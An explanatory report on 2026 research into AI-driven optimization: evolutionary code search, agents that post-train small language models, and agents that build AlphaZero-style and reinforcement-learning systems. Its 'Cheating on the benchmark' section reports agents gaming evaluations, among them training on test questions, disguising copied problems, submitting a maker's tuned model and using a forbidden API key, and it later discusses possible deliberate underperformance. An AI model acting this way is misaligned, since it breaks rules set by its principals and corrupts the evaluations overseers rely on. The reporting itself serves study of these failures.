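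Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's collection. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the batch method did so on six. On the circle-packing problem, independent sampling reached 2.632, slightly below the old human record, and the batch method reached 2.6359, slightly above AlphaEvolve. In a separate test on ten programming contests, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

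The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and part of its budget went to weaker Gemini models while the simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lange and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in their own experiments, where always restarting from the first program did worst and weighted parent selection did best.

A small calculation shows how both results could be right. Suppose a record program needs five separate ideas, and a model gets each one right once in 100 attempts. A single answer will contain all five once in 10 billion attempts, while a search that saves each success needs about 500. But if the model gets each idea right half the time, one answer in 32 contains all five, and evolution adds little. Wang and colleagues found support for the first case with their 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they trained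 it but made it start from the first program every time, it did much worse than the same model with an evolving database and no training.

If this explanation is correct, better language models make the toolkit less necessary. Independent sampling needs only a loop of a few lines that almost any programmer could write, so withholding OpenEvolve from a system with access to a strong model would achieve little. Gideoni and colleagues also mention a later project in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

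Neither simple method matches AlphaEvolve on every problem. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Mathematicians had found an arrangement of 592, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. With 20 dollars, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and the simple methods reached 438. A user who knew the literature and put the old arrangement into the starting program would have begun at 592.

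### How the problem is framed

Gideoni and colleagues got their largest improvement by changing a problem instead of the search. The problem, an uncertainty inequality, concerns how tightly one can confine certain features of a function and of its Fourier transform at the same time. Researchers try to lower an upper bound by finding better functions, which they build as weighted sums of standard polynomials. AlphaEvolve used four terms and lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods matched this result, which suggests that four terms allow nothing better. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight terms. All three methods reached 0.3482 on the same 20-dollar budget, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

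Hints in the prompt can also affect results, though a hint that helps one search may not help another. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circles contains expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre and using a particular optimization routine. ShinkaEvolve found the record arrangement in all three runs with this advice, but in only one of three with a plain description. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse.

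People who use AlphaEvolve for research describe similar difficulties. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of such users, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores led the search to valid solutions. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) also reports that the system was sensitive to the scoring function. Google Cloud advises users to avoid pass-or-fail scores, because they give every failed candidate the same score, however close it came to passing.

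Lack of expertise therefore still limits what a mild optimizer can get from a search, but the missing expertise is now about the problem rather than optimization. A system that knows a subject well may need no other skill. This limit is also weakening, because language models can supply some of the framing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 write the hints for three of their five problems. A strong model could plausibly also suggest switching to eight polynomial terms, but these toolkits give it no opportunity to do so because the evaluator stays fixed during the search.

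### When the evaluator is slow, noisy or wrong

Some evaluators are exact but slow. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026) describes a search for a better bound on how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. Each candidate ran for about five hours on a graphics processor. The search used ordinary rounded numbers, and the researchers checked only the final solution in exact arithmetic. This works well whenever a strict final test can catch errors that a looser test missed.

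Existing software often comes with a usable evaluator, because the old version shows what the correct output is. Heidelberg University's *Agentic Algorithm Engineering (AAE)* packages a loop of hypotheses, measurements and correctness checks for Claude Code and Codex. It made a program for finding minimum cuts in networks 8.9 times faster without changing any of the cuts. *CodeEvolve* (Singh, 2026), a different toolkit from the earlier one of the same name, extends OpenEvolve to business software. It combines unit tests, speed measurements and a language model's review, and it made seven slow functions in a large Java program about 15 times faster on average. Unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so a faster function may still fail on others.

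When scores are noisy, a search can also select a candidate that was merely lucky. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design agent scaffolds, the software that organizes a language model's work, for a mathematics competition. They scored each scaffold on 30 questions, three times each, and reported that the winner beat simple majority voting. Gideoni and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer questions and found that majority voting did better than every scaffold from an automated search. The searches had mostly picked lucky scaffolds because they used so few questions.

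A wrong evaluator is the hardest mistake to notice, even for experts. AlphaEvolve's developers made one in their code for a problem called the third autocorrelation inequality. They took the absolute value of a maximum where the mathematics requires the maximum of absolute values, so a function with a large negative value could score better than it should have. AlphaEvolve reported an improvement from 1.4581 to 1.4557, but Wang and colleagues found that, under the correct formula, neither the earlier function nor AlphaEvolve's achieves its stated bound. The search had worked as intended, but on a slightly different problem. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the evaluator in a separate file that the evolving programs couldn't rewrite to raise their scores.

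False successes will outnumber real ones if the evaluator's mistakes are more common than true improvements. If one candidate in 100,000 is a true improvement and the evaluator wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 10,000, the search will accept about ten false improvements for every real one. A search that draws many samples from a weak model needs an especially reliable evaluator, because most of the candidates are bad.

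For many tasks, nobody has an automatic evaluator. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments, and Lange and colleagues restrict ShinkaEvolve to problems with a clear numerical objective. No function can quickly calculate whether a new drug is safe, a negotiation will succeed, or a law will work. A language model can grade attempts at such tasks, but the search could exploit the grader's mistakes, as the trained models did in Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiments.

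## Training a language model with and without packaged tools

The evolutionary toolkits mostly use a language model without training it further, but training helped Wang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model more than extra samples did. A freshly pretrained language model, called a base model, has only learned to continue text, so if someone asks it for the capital of Peru, it may respond with more quiz questions. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into one that answers questions, writes code or operates other software. Of the optimizers that people can start with downloadable tools, post-training comes closest to what alignment theorists worry about, because it can produce an agent that acts in the world.

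### Learning from examples and from a grader

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt and a good answer. At each position in the answer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training minimizes the average of

−log p(next token in the example | prompt and earlier tokens)

If the model gives the example's token a probability of 0.1, this loss is 2.3, and at 0.9 it is 0.1. The model gradually learns to write answers like those in the data. SFT by itself is fairly mild because, like a quantilizer with q = 1, it imitates a distribution and doesn't search for anything better than the examples.

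Reinforcement learning with a grader does search for something better. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with one another. If the rewards in the group are r, the advantage of answer i is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

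Every token in the answer gets this advantage, which then enters a clipped objective like PPO's. The group's average replaces PPO's value function.

Suppose the model tries an arithmetic problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, less than 1% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. Practitioners therefore often start with SFT to raise the success rate, then switch to GRPO.

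### What the frameworks take over

An SFT program has to load the model, put each conversation into the right format, pack the examples into batches, compute the loss, update billions of weights without running out of memory, and save the result in a form other software can read. GRPO also needs a fast way to generate answers, and the generator has to receive the new weights after every update. Free frameworks do all of this. TRL and LlamaFactory cover the common methods, verl handles large reinforcement-learning runs on many processors, and rLLM trains agents that take many steps before they get a reward.

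In LlamaFactory, a fine-tuning run is a settings file:

```
model_name_or_path: Qwen/Qwen3-1.7B-Base
stage: sft
do_train: true
finetuning_type: full
dataset: my_examples
template: qwen3
cutoff_len: 4096
learning_rate: 1.0e-5
num_train_epochs: 2
output_dir: trained_model
```

The command `llamafactory-cli train settings.yaml` starts training, and a second short file gives the framework the location of the examples. With GRPO, the user also provides a grader, a function that takes answers and returns numbers. For school arithmetic, the grader can compare the last number in each answer with the solution.

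Hosted services also manage the hardware. With Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, the user's program can run on a laptop. The program sends examples to the service, which updates the weights on its own machines and returns samples from the trained model.

The user still has to provide a dataset, a grader and a settings file, and any of them can be wrong without causing an error message. For example, chat models end each answer with a special marker that tells the software to stop. If the training examples lack the marker, or the settings specify a different one, the trained model answers correctly but keeps generating text until it reaches the length limit. A grader that checks the last number in the output will mark most of those answers wrong.

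### Ten hours on one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can do this work. Each agent gets a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, a test to improve it on, and ten hours with one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It has internet access but no starter code, training data or settings. People therefore supply the objective, the evaluator and the computing power, while the agent has to find data, choose a method and diagnose failures. The 28 tasks pair each of four base models with each of seven tests, which cover areas including competition mathematics, science questions, programming and health advice.

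In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a base model from Google, at writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent searched the web for training data, wrote a supervised fine-tuning script that filtered out the test's own problems, and began training on 203,178 examples. After nearly six hours, the command timed out with only 38% of the training done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and training finished. The evaluation software then could not load the result because a configuration file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also handles images and needs the file for that, and downloaded it. The model now solved 28.7% of the problems, and a last round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes. The agent had to diagnose each obstacle, but none came from the training algorithm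 itself.

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven test scores, with more weight on tests where the makers' own post-training raised scores less.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Base models shown a few solved examples | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The makers' own tuned versions | 51.1% |

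Claude Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' score, but this is less impressive given that base models reach 18.1% with no training if the prompt contains a few solved examples (third row). Many of the base models' failures are formatting errors. They scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would score 25%. Rank and colleagues expect agents can reach about 30% overall just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think approaching 50% will probably take reinforcement learning, copying from a stronger model, or new methods.

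Format matters most in function calling, where the model has to turn a request into a correctly written call to a program. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average on this test from 1.5% to 75.9%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's tuned version scores 67%. However, Google's model also has to do many other things, all of which the agent could sacrifice. This agent's function-calling results are also suspect because it trained on the test's questions in other runs. But an agent also beat the official version of SmolLM3-3B by 91% to 84%, even though Hugging Face had trained that model specifically to use tools.

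Rank and colleagues put the fees at $600–750 per run for Claude Opus 4.6 and under $35 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A run seems to mean all 28 tasks, since the Gemma task above cost $4.62 in fees with Claude Opus 4.5. Renting the processor adds at most $30 per task, so even with Opus 4.6, one attempt at training a small language model would cost less than $60.

All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using TRL or Hugging Face's general training code. Only Claude models tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and always after a round of SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it on a third of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 3%. Most of the training runs therefore taught a model to imitate examples, which is mild optimization by itself. The stronger optimization came from the agents, which tested each result, changed the data or settings, and trained again, in some cases going through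 ten versions of the script. Limiting an agent to SFT wouldn't make the whole process mild.

### Cheating on the benchmark

The rules forbid agents to train on the test data, change the evaluation software or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and any flagged run gets the base model's score. When Rank and colleagues added more agents, the checker flagged contaminated training data 23 times.

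Some of the cheating was crude. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train Qwen3-1.7B, then submitted the maker's own tuned version. Claude Opus 4.6 was sneakier on the programming test. It copied problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names.

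GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule that it had written down earlier. The agents had a key to OpenAI's models for scoring, and the instructions prohibited any other use. About two and a half hours into one task, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. About seven hours in, after a series of failed training runs, it used the key for that anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once.

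Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, but the evidence for a general pattern is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Nobody prompted the flagged agents to misbehave. They had a score to raise and limited skill at raising it honestly, and copying the answers takes less skill than post-training. If a mild optimizer starts such an agent, the agent's limited skill at training models may lead it to exploit the evaluator.

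In July 2026 the benchmark's developers released v1.1, a version hardened against cheating. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official v1.1 scores of 27.2% for GPT-5.5, 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reaches 27.9%, up from 23.2% in the March paper. Newer models have kept improving even as cheating got harder, but the ones listed are still far below the makers' 51.1%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports results on a shorter version with 12 tasks and five hours for each. The new models chose data and ran experiments better than GPT-5.5, but they often "collapse to a narrow set of strategies" and couldn't reliably carry out a full post-training recipe across different models and goals.

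### The same models with packaged workflows

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, took the benchmark's tasks and gave the agents a package of written instructions and scripts that captures how experienced engineers work. It has four parts:

- *Data processing.* Before deciding on a format for its examples, the agent has to read the test's evaluation script. It then checks the finished dataset for garbage, duplicates and leaked test questions.
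- *Training.* The agent has to use LlamaFactory, starting with a small trial run, and has to fix any failure there. It may not switch to another framework.
- *Evaluation.* The agent runs the official test, reads 15 random answers, and decides whether each kind of failure comes from the data, the training or the answer format.
- *Logging and planning.* After each round, the agent records what it tried and what happened. Before the next one, it names the main problem and says what would count as success.

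The package contains nothing secret and no new algorithm. The agents without it could also install TRL, LlamaFactory or anything else, and Rank and colleagues' agents used such libraries without being told to. The comparison therefore measures what packaged experience adds to libraries that are already available, and does not show how an agent would do without libraries.

| Agent | Without the package | With the package |
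|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 |

Codex and OpenCode are agent scaffolds. In the same scaffold, the package, a set of instructions and scripts, brought DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost exactly level with an unaided GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 led by 7.6 points when neither model had the package and by 3.8 when both did, so the package helped the weaker of these two models about twice as much.

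Yu and colleagues give no error bars, so it is hard to know how far to trust these numbers. Rank and colleagues had measured GPT-5.4 in Codex at 20.2, with a standard deviation of 2.4, while Yu and colleagues got 23.21 without the package, on a slower processor. This 3-point difference between two nearly identical tests is almost as large as the 3.7 points that GPT-5.4 gained from the package in Codex. GPT-5.4 gained a similar amount in OpenCode, which makes the benefit somewhat more credible. DeepSeek's gain of 7.5 points is harder to explain as noise, but it is uneven. Nearly half of it comes from tasks with Gemma-3-4B, where the score rose from 10.4 to 24.0, while the score on SmolLM3-3B rose by only one point.

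### Incomplete packages

Yu and colleagues also removed one part of the package at a time, using GPT-5.4 in Codex on the seven tasks with Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Score | Evaluation commands that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete package | 32.6 | 7.6% |
| Without data processing | 29.1 | 7.0% |
| No package | 26.7 | not reported |
| Without logging and planning | 24.1 | 19.6% |
| Without evaluation | 24.0 | 22.8% |
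| Without training | 20.2 | 12.0% |

The agent did worse with three of the four incomplete packages than with no package. Removing the training part caused the largest loss, although training commands failed no more often without it. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to what happens after training. The training part sets where and in what form the agent saves the finished model, and the evaluation part relies on that convention. Without it, the agent got confused about which files to test. It went from training to evaluation 58 times, compared with 111 times with the complete package and 86 times with none.

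Seven tasks are too few to rank the three worst versions with confidence. But the general result is plausible, because an agent without the package develops a procedure that suits it, while an agent with three quarters of the package has to fill a gap in a procedure it didn't design. This limits how much collecting good tools from different places can lower the skill requirement, since somebody has to make them work together.

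The table also shows that the list of six requirements for a launch undercounts the work. The list omits logging, yet the number of trips from training to evaluation fell to 30 when logging and planning were both removed. Over ten hours, an agent has to keep track of things a person remembers without thinking of it as a skill, such as which model it last tested, which server is running and which bugs it has already fixed.

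### Models too weak for the package

Yu and colleagues also tried smaller models, such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and found that they performed poorly. Gao and colleagues later tested two such models, giving them the AutoTrainess workflows and suitable training data already downloaded. Qwen3.5-9B scored 7.72, against 7.53 for the base models without further training. It completed a training run in only 10 of the 28 tasks and improved the base model in one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 13.08 and completed a run in 15 tasks. Both often failed while writing the training script or configuring the run.

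CMA-ES could make up for a very small model because it ran the search itself. The AutoTrainess package provides instructions, but the agent still has to write a script that converts a dataset it has never seen and interpret the error when the script crashes. Written instructions don't remove the need for that ability, although a program that did the conversion would.

The package may add little to the strongest models. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 with the workflows in Gao and colleagues' tests, compared with its official score of 27.2. Their processor was less powerful than the official one, which may hide some of the benefit. Models of intermediate ability seem to gain the most.

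### Reinforcement learning run by agents

PostTrainBench rewards SFT, so it provides little evidence about whether agents can set up reinforcement learning, the method that optimizes hardest. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with six tasks. In the most demanding tasks, the model being trained has to act in an environment and learn from its own attempts.

On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent raised a model's score from 5.97 to 93.28. It trained the model first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, while the model played the game. ALFWorld is close to an ideal case for GRPO because the game reports whether a chore is done and a language model can play it repeatedly. It was the only task where online reinforcement learning gave the best final result, and SFT was the better choice on all the others.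 On DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions that take many web searches, the best gain was 2.75 points, within the noise of the evaluation.

In one scaffold, replacing the language model that drove the agent raised the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. Both models had access to the same frameworks, so the frameworks' usefulness evidently depended on the driving model's skill.

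A fixed program can supply some of that skill. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tunes GRPO runs in verl and leaves a language model only two jobs. The program keeps a tree of training runs, in which each branch continues from a saved version of the model being trained with different settings, and it picks a promising branch with a standard search rule. The language model then uses charts of the run so far to identify what is going wrong and propose new settings. Every 15 minutes during training, it also compares the run with the best one yet and decides whether to stop it, and it stopped 62% of runs early.

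In the chemistry task, for instance, the trained model suddenly moved much further from its starting point, as the KL measure rose 16-fold, and its answers grew longer without getting better. The language model running the training then increased the penalty for this movement fivefold, and the score rose again. An experienced engineer might well have done the same. Fang and colleagues had helped by describing what each measurement means, because language models tend to misread those measurements.

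They compared the system with an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and planned its own experiments:

| Task | Before training | Agent | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9% | 37.0% | 40.5% |
| Questions about biomedical papers | 31.6% | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Music theory | 51.4% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| General science | 53.6% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

The fixed program won each time, by between 2 and 4 points. Its language model fees across the four tasks were $48, compared with $3,545 for the agent, because each of the agent's steps included the entire conversation so far. The agent also got fewer attempts, but Fang and colleagues report that LLMZero matched or beat it when they limited both to a similar number. On chemistry, the agent even lost to one of the baselines that kept the same settings throughout training. That baseline scored 39.4%.

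This kind of package is more useful than a manual to a system with modest skills, because the language model only has to read a chart and suggest some numbers. It doesn't have to plan a project or remember earlier work. The main obstacle is computing power. LLMZero used between 4,159 and 10,013 processor-hours per task, which even at a dollar an hour would cost far more than the language model.

It also can't train an ability that the model lacks entirely. On nine kinds of chemistry question, including those that ask for an improved molecule, every method scored zero. Fang and colleagues explain that the small model can't write valid chemical formulas in the required notation. When every answer in a group scores zero, GRPO's advantages are all zero, whatever the settings.

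### Training the skill into a small model

Since the AutoTrainess workflows did little for small models, Gao and colleagues tried to put the experience into the models' weights. They built a system that turns datasets from research papers into post-training tasks, and called the resulting 281 tasks RSI-Dojo. They then recorded stronger models working through these tasks with an improved version of the AutoTrainess package. They kept the 324 sessions that avoided a list of known mistakes and ended with a better model than they started with. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its score with the standard workflows from 13.08 to 29.95.

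| Agent, with the AutoTrainess workflows | Score | Tasks with a completed training run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.72 | 10 of 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning | 16.46 | 24 of 28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08 | 15 of 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.80 | 28 of 28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after fine-tuning | 29.95 | 28 of 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.36 | 28 of 28 |

The model had failed to complete any training run in almost half of the tasks, but it now did slightly better than GPT-5.5. Some of what it learned is routine, such as correctly setting the marker that ends an answer and updating all of the base model's weights, where GPT-5.4 usually trains a small add-on. It also learned to study wrong answers before changing the data. On a shorter, 12-task version of the benchmark, training on sessions that passed both tests gave a score of 53.3, while dropping either requirement lowered the score to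 around 30 or below.

The fine-tuned model's skill is narrower than one would expect from its overall score. It is weak at training models for competition mathematics because the filter removed the recorded sessions on hard mathematics, which rarely improved a model. It is also weak at training them for creative writing, where the best results often come from copying a stronger model, which none of its examples showed. Every task came with a working evaluator, so it had no practice in building one. Gao and colleagues have not tried using it to train its own successor.

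Even so, the result means that a lack of skill is less likely to stop someone from launching a powerful optimizer. Gao and colleagues published their data and trained on it with SFT. Someone who can run SFT on a 35-billion-parameter model can therefore produce an agent that does post-training about as well as GPT-5.5, without knowing what the agent learned from each of the 324 sessions.

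## Agents that write the optimizer themselves when no library is given

In nearly all the cases so far, an AI system could call an optimizer that someone else had written. Taking such tools away is the most direct way to find out how much they help. Two groups did this in 2026, one with a board game and the other with the software that AI companies use to build language models. The strongest agents wrote working replacements within hours, while many weaker ones wrote programs that ran but optimized very little.

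### Self-play with tree search

AlphaZero is a method that DeepMind introduced in 2017 for learning a board game from nothing but its rules. A neural network looks at a position and returns two things: a probability P for each legal move, and a guess at who will win, from −1 to 1. The program doesn't play directly from these guesses. It first searches a tree of possible continuations:

1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest value of Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n). Do the same in the next position, and so on, until the search reaches a position it hasn't seen.
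2. Have the network estimate who will win from there.
3. Pass the estimate back along the path, changing its sign at every move, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, then choose a move according to how often the search tried each one.

Here Q is a move's average result so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 60 times, with Q = 0.2 and P = 0.5, so A scores 0.28. It has tried move B only 4 times, with Q = 0.1 and P = 0.2, so B scores 0.50. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average result so far.

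The program plays thousands of games against itself this way. The network then learns to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. The loop has no rule for stopping once play is good enough.

The game's rules supply a fast and exact evaluator, so the person or agent building the system mainly has to write the search, train the network and notice mistakes. Many of the mistakes produce no error message. If the programmer forgets to change the sign in the third step, the program still runs, but each side looks for moves that help its opponent.

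### Connect Four in three hours

In an experiment published in April 2026, four coding agents each had three hours on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card to build an AlphaZero-style player for Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. They received a short description of the task and PyTorch, a general library for neural networks, but no code for the tree search or the self-play. Their container could connect to public software repositories, so they may have been able to download a library for those parts. The instructions forbade a perfect solver in the program that played the games.

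Connect Four is a solved game in which the player who moves first can always win. The experimenters used this to test the agents' programs against a strong solver. A program that moves first can beat the solver, but only if it makes no mistake that gives the win away. Each agent made eight attempts. Moving first, Claude Opus 4.7's programs beat the solver in seven attempts, Claude Opus 4.6's in two, and GPT-5.4's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in none. With so few attempts, Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 could still be luck, but its lead over the other two is statistically significant.

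When the experimenters started designing the task in January 2026, no leading agent could complete it reliably. By April, it was almost too easy for the best agent.

Most of the failures arose outside the tree search. Three of Gemini's eight programs broke down in the tournament because they used absolute file paths, which the instructions prohibited. In one attempt, Gemini cited draws in every practice game as evidence that its network had converged to perfect play. The first player wins under perfect play, so the draws suggested that the network was still making mistakes. A library would have supplied a correct search here without correcting Gemini's mistaken belief about the game.

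GPT-5.4's results are hard to interpret because it worked for an average of only 0.92 hours out of the three it was given. The experimenters reran the test with casual messages from an invented hobbyist who wanted to beat a friend. GPT-5.4 then worked for 2.73 hours on average, and its programs did somewhat better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experimenters suspected that it had held back in the original test but couldn't establish this, because the wording of the two prompts differed in many ways. Whether or not it held back, an agent's failure to build an optimizer in a test is weak evidence that it can't.

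The experimenters wrote that they lacked machine-learning experience and couldn't have written the full task description without Claude's help, which may have given the Claude models an advantage. Their hobbyist messages were much shorter and still produced working players, so they needed little skill at building optimizers. They did have to know that AlphaZero-style methods exist, choose a game with an exact evaluator, and set up a machine. The first requirement may be the easiest to overlook. An agent has a harder task if it must discover for itself that tree search suits its problem than if its instructions name the method.

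AlphaZero for Connect Four is also a popular programming exercise, so the agents had probably been trained on many versions of it, and taking away the package didn't remove that knowledge. The experimenters suspect that some programs relied partly on techniques other than the requested tree search, but they didn't have time to check every program.

### Six systems from minimal code

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with six tasks that cover most of what it takes to build an AI agent. The researchers tested 11 agents, which combined seven language models with two scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code. The agents had no internet access and between 4 and 12 hours to work, and they usually started from a bare program instead of a mature framework. For comparison, the researchers ran a well-known human-built system on the same hardware.

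| Task | Human-built system | Its score | Claude Opus 5.5 | Agents that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch (perplexity, lower is better) | OLMo 2 recipe | 14.17 | 12.77 | 4 |
| Prepare a model for later reinforcement learning | PRISM recipe | 0.175 | 0.319 | 3 |
| Train a coding model by reinforcement learning | Miles | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0 |
| Serve a large model to many users (simulated dollars per processor-hour) | SGLang | 8.18 | 11.52 | 2 |
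| Write an agent scaffold | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1 |
| Run 28 models on shared hardware | Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 | 2 |

The overall index is the average ratio of an agent's score to the human-built system's, so 1 means equal on average. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 1.25, and the other ten agents averaged 0.60. More than half of Opus 5.5's margin over 1 comes from one task, preparing a model for reinforcement learning, where it scored 1.8 times as high as the human-built system. Its agent scaffold won by one additional bug fix among 15 test results.

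Each score also comes from a single run, and repeated runs can differ a lot. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the serving task with Claude Opus 5.5 at four lower reasoning settings, it beat SGLang at two and lost at the other two, partly because it stopped long before the time limit. GPT-6.1 Sol beat SGLang only at its highest setting. When the researchers made it delegate work to copies of itself, its income fell from 9.70 to 2.09 dollars per processor-hour. It assigned the copies small improvements to the slow starting program and never replaced that program, whereas it had done so within the first hour when working alone.

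The test still gave the agents some libraries. They had PyTorch for the serving task and, for the second task in the table, Megatron-LM, the training framework used for the human result. They generally lacked the software layer above these libraries, which makes the separate parts work as one system.

### A reinforcement-learning system for a coding model

In the task closest to launching a powerful optimizer, the agents had to train GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to solve programming problems through a command line. They had 12 hours on four GB300s (recent Nvidia data-centre processors) and 655 practice problems with automatic tests. The agents were not allowed to train the model to imitate good examples, so all improvement had to come from reinforcement learning. The score averages the share of problems solved on two sets, one of 73 problems like those in training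 and one of 100 real software bugs that the agents never saw.

Miles, the human-built framework, repeats a cycle that the agents had to reproduce:

1. A server runs the current model on a batch of problems. The model types commands into a sandbox, reads their output and types more, often for dozens of turns.
2. The tests in each sandbox decide the reward.
3. A training program works out which attempts did better than others on the same problem, as in GRPO, and updates the weights.
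4. The server loads the new weights.

People supplied the objective, the tests, the sandboxes and the processors. The agents had to write most of the code connecting them, choose the algorithm, and divide the processors between running the model and training it. That division matters because training stalls until long attempts finish, and only about a hundred updates fit in 12 hours.

Without further training, the model scored 0.384. Miles raised this to 0.539. Three agents did about as well: Claude Opus 5.5 (0.533), GPT-6.1 Sol (0.530) and Claude Opus 5 (0.517). Opus 5.5's model and the Miles model each solved 18 problems that the other didn't. The eight agents built on open-weight models all scored significantly below Miles, and seven of their scores were indistinguishable from the score without further training.

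Two details separated the successful agents from most of the others, and neither appears in a textbook account of reinforcement learning. The first is rounding. Large models usually store their weights in a compact format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of that size changes nothing. A run can compute a hundred correct updates and lose most of them. Claude Opus 5 chose a higher learning rate to avoid this, and the other two agents kept a second, more precise copy of the weights.

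The second detail is that the server and the training program calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, because they use different code. The ratio ρ in PPO's and GRPO's objectives compares new probabilities with old ones, so this discrepancy looks like a policy change when the policy hasn't changed. All three successful agents measured the discrepancy and either corrected for it or discarded updates where it was too large.

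Claude Opus 5.5 also added refinements of its own. It let three processors generate attempts without waiting for the fourth, which did the training. It tried each problem four times and added four more attempts only if some had succeeded and others had failed, because a group with identical rewards gives GRPO no training signal. It trained only 1.5 billion of the 30 billion parameters, so it could send new weights to the server in under a second. GPT-6.1 Sol independently chose to train the same 1.5 billion.

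The less successful agents mostly failed at ordinary programming:

| System | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 0.384 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex | Made one update, then lost some of the trained weights when saving the model | 0.442 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | Rounded away almost every update by restarting from a BF16 copy | 0.422 |
| GLM 5.3 in Codex | Made two updates and stopped after 1.5 hours | 0.399 |
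| MiniMax M3 in Claude Code | Made three updates and chose its final version by a success rate that belonged to the version before | 0.392 |
| MiniMax M3 in Codex | Trained on the untrained model's attempts, with the output of every command missing | 0.182 |
| Miles | | 0.539 |

DeepSeek's single, partly lost update can hardly account for a rise of 0.058, so differences of that size are probably noise. Only the last agent in Codex clearly changed the model, and it made the model worse. Its software gave the sandboxes the wrong identity, which made the system cancel almost half of the attempts as faulty. It then counted some of these as failures by the model. After training, the model often reasoned until it hit the length limit, and it fixed 9 of the 100 bugs, compared with 33 before.

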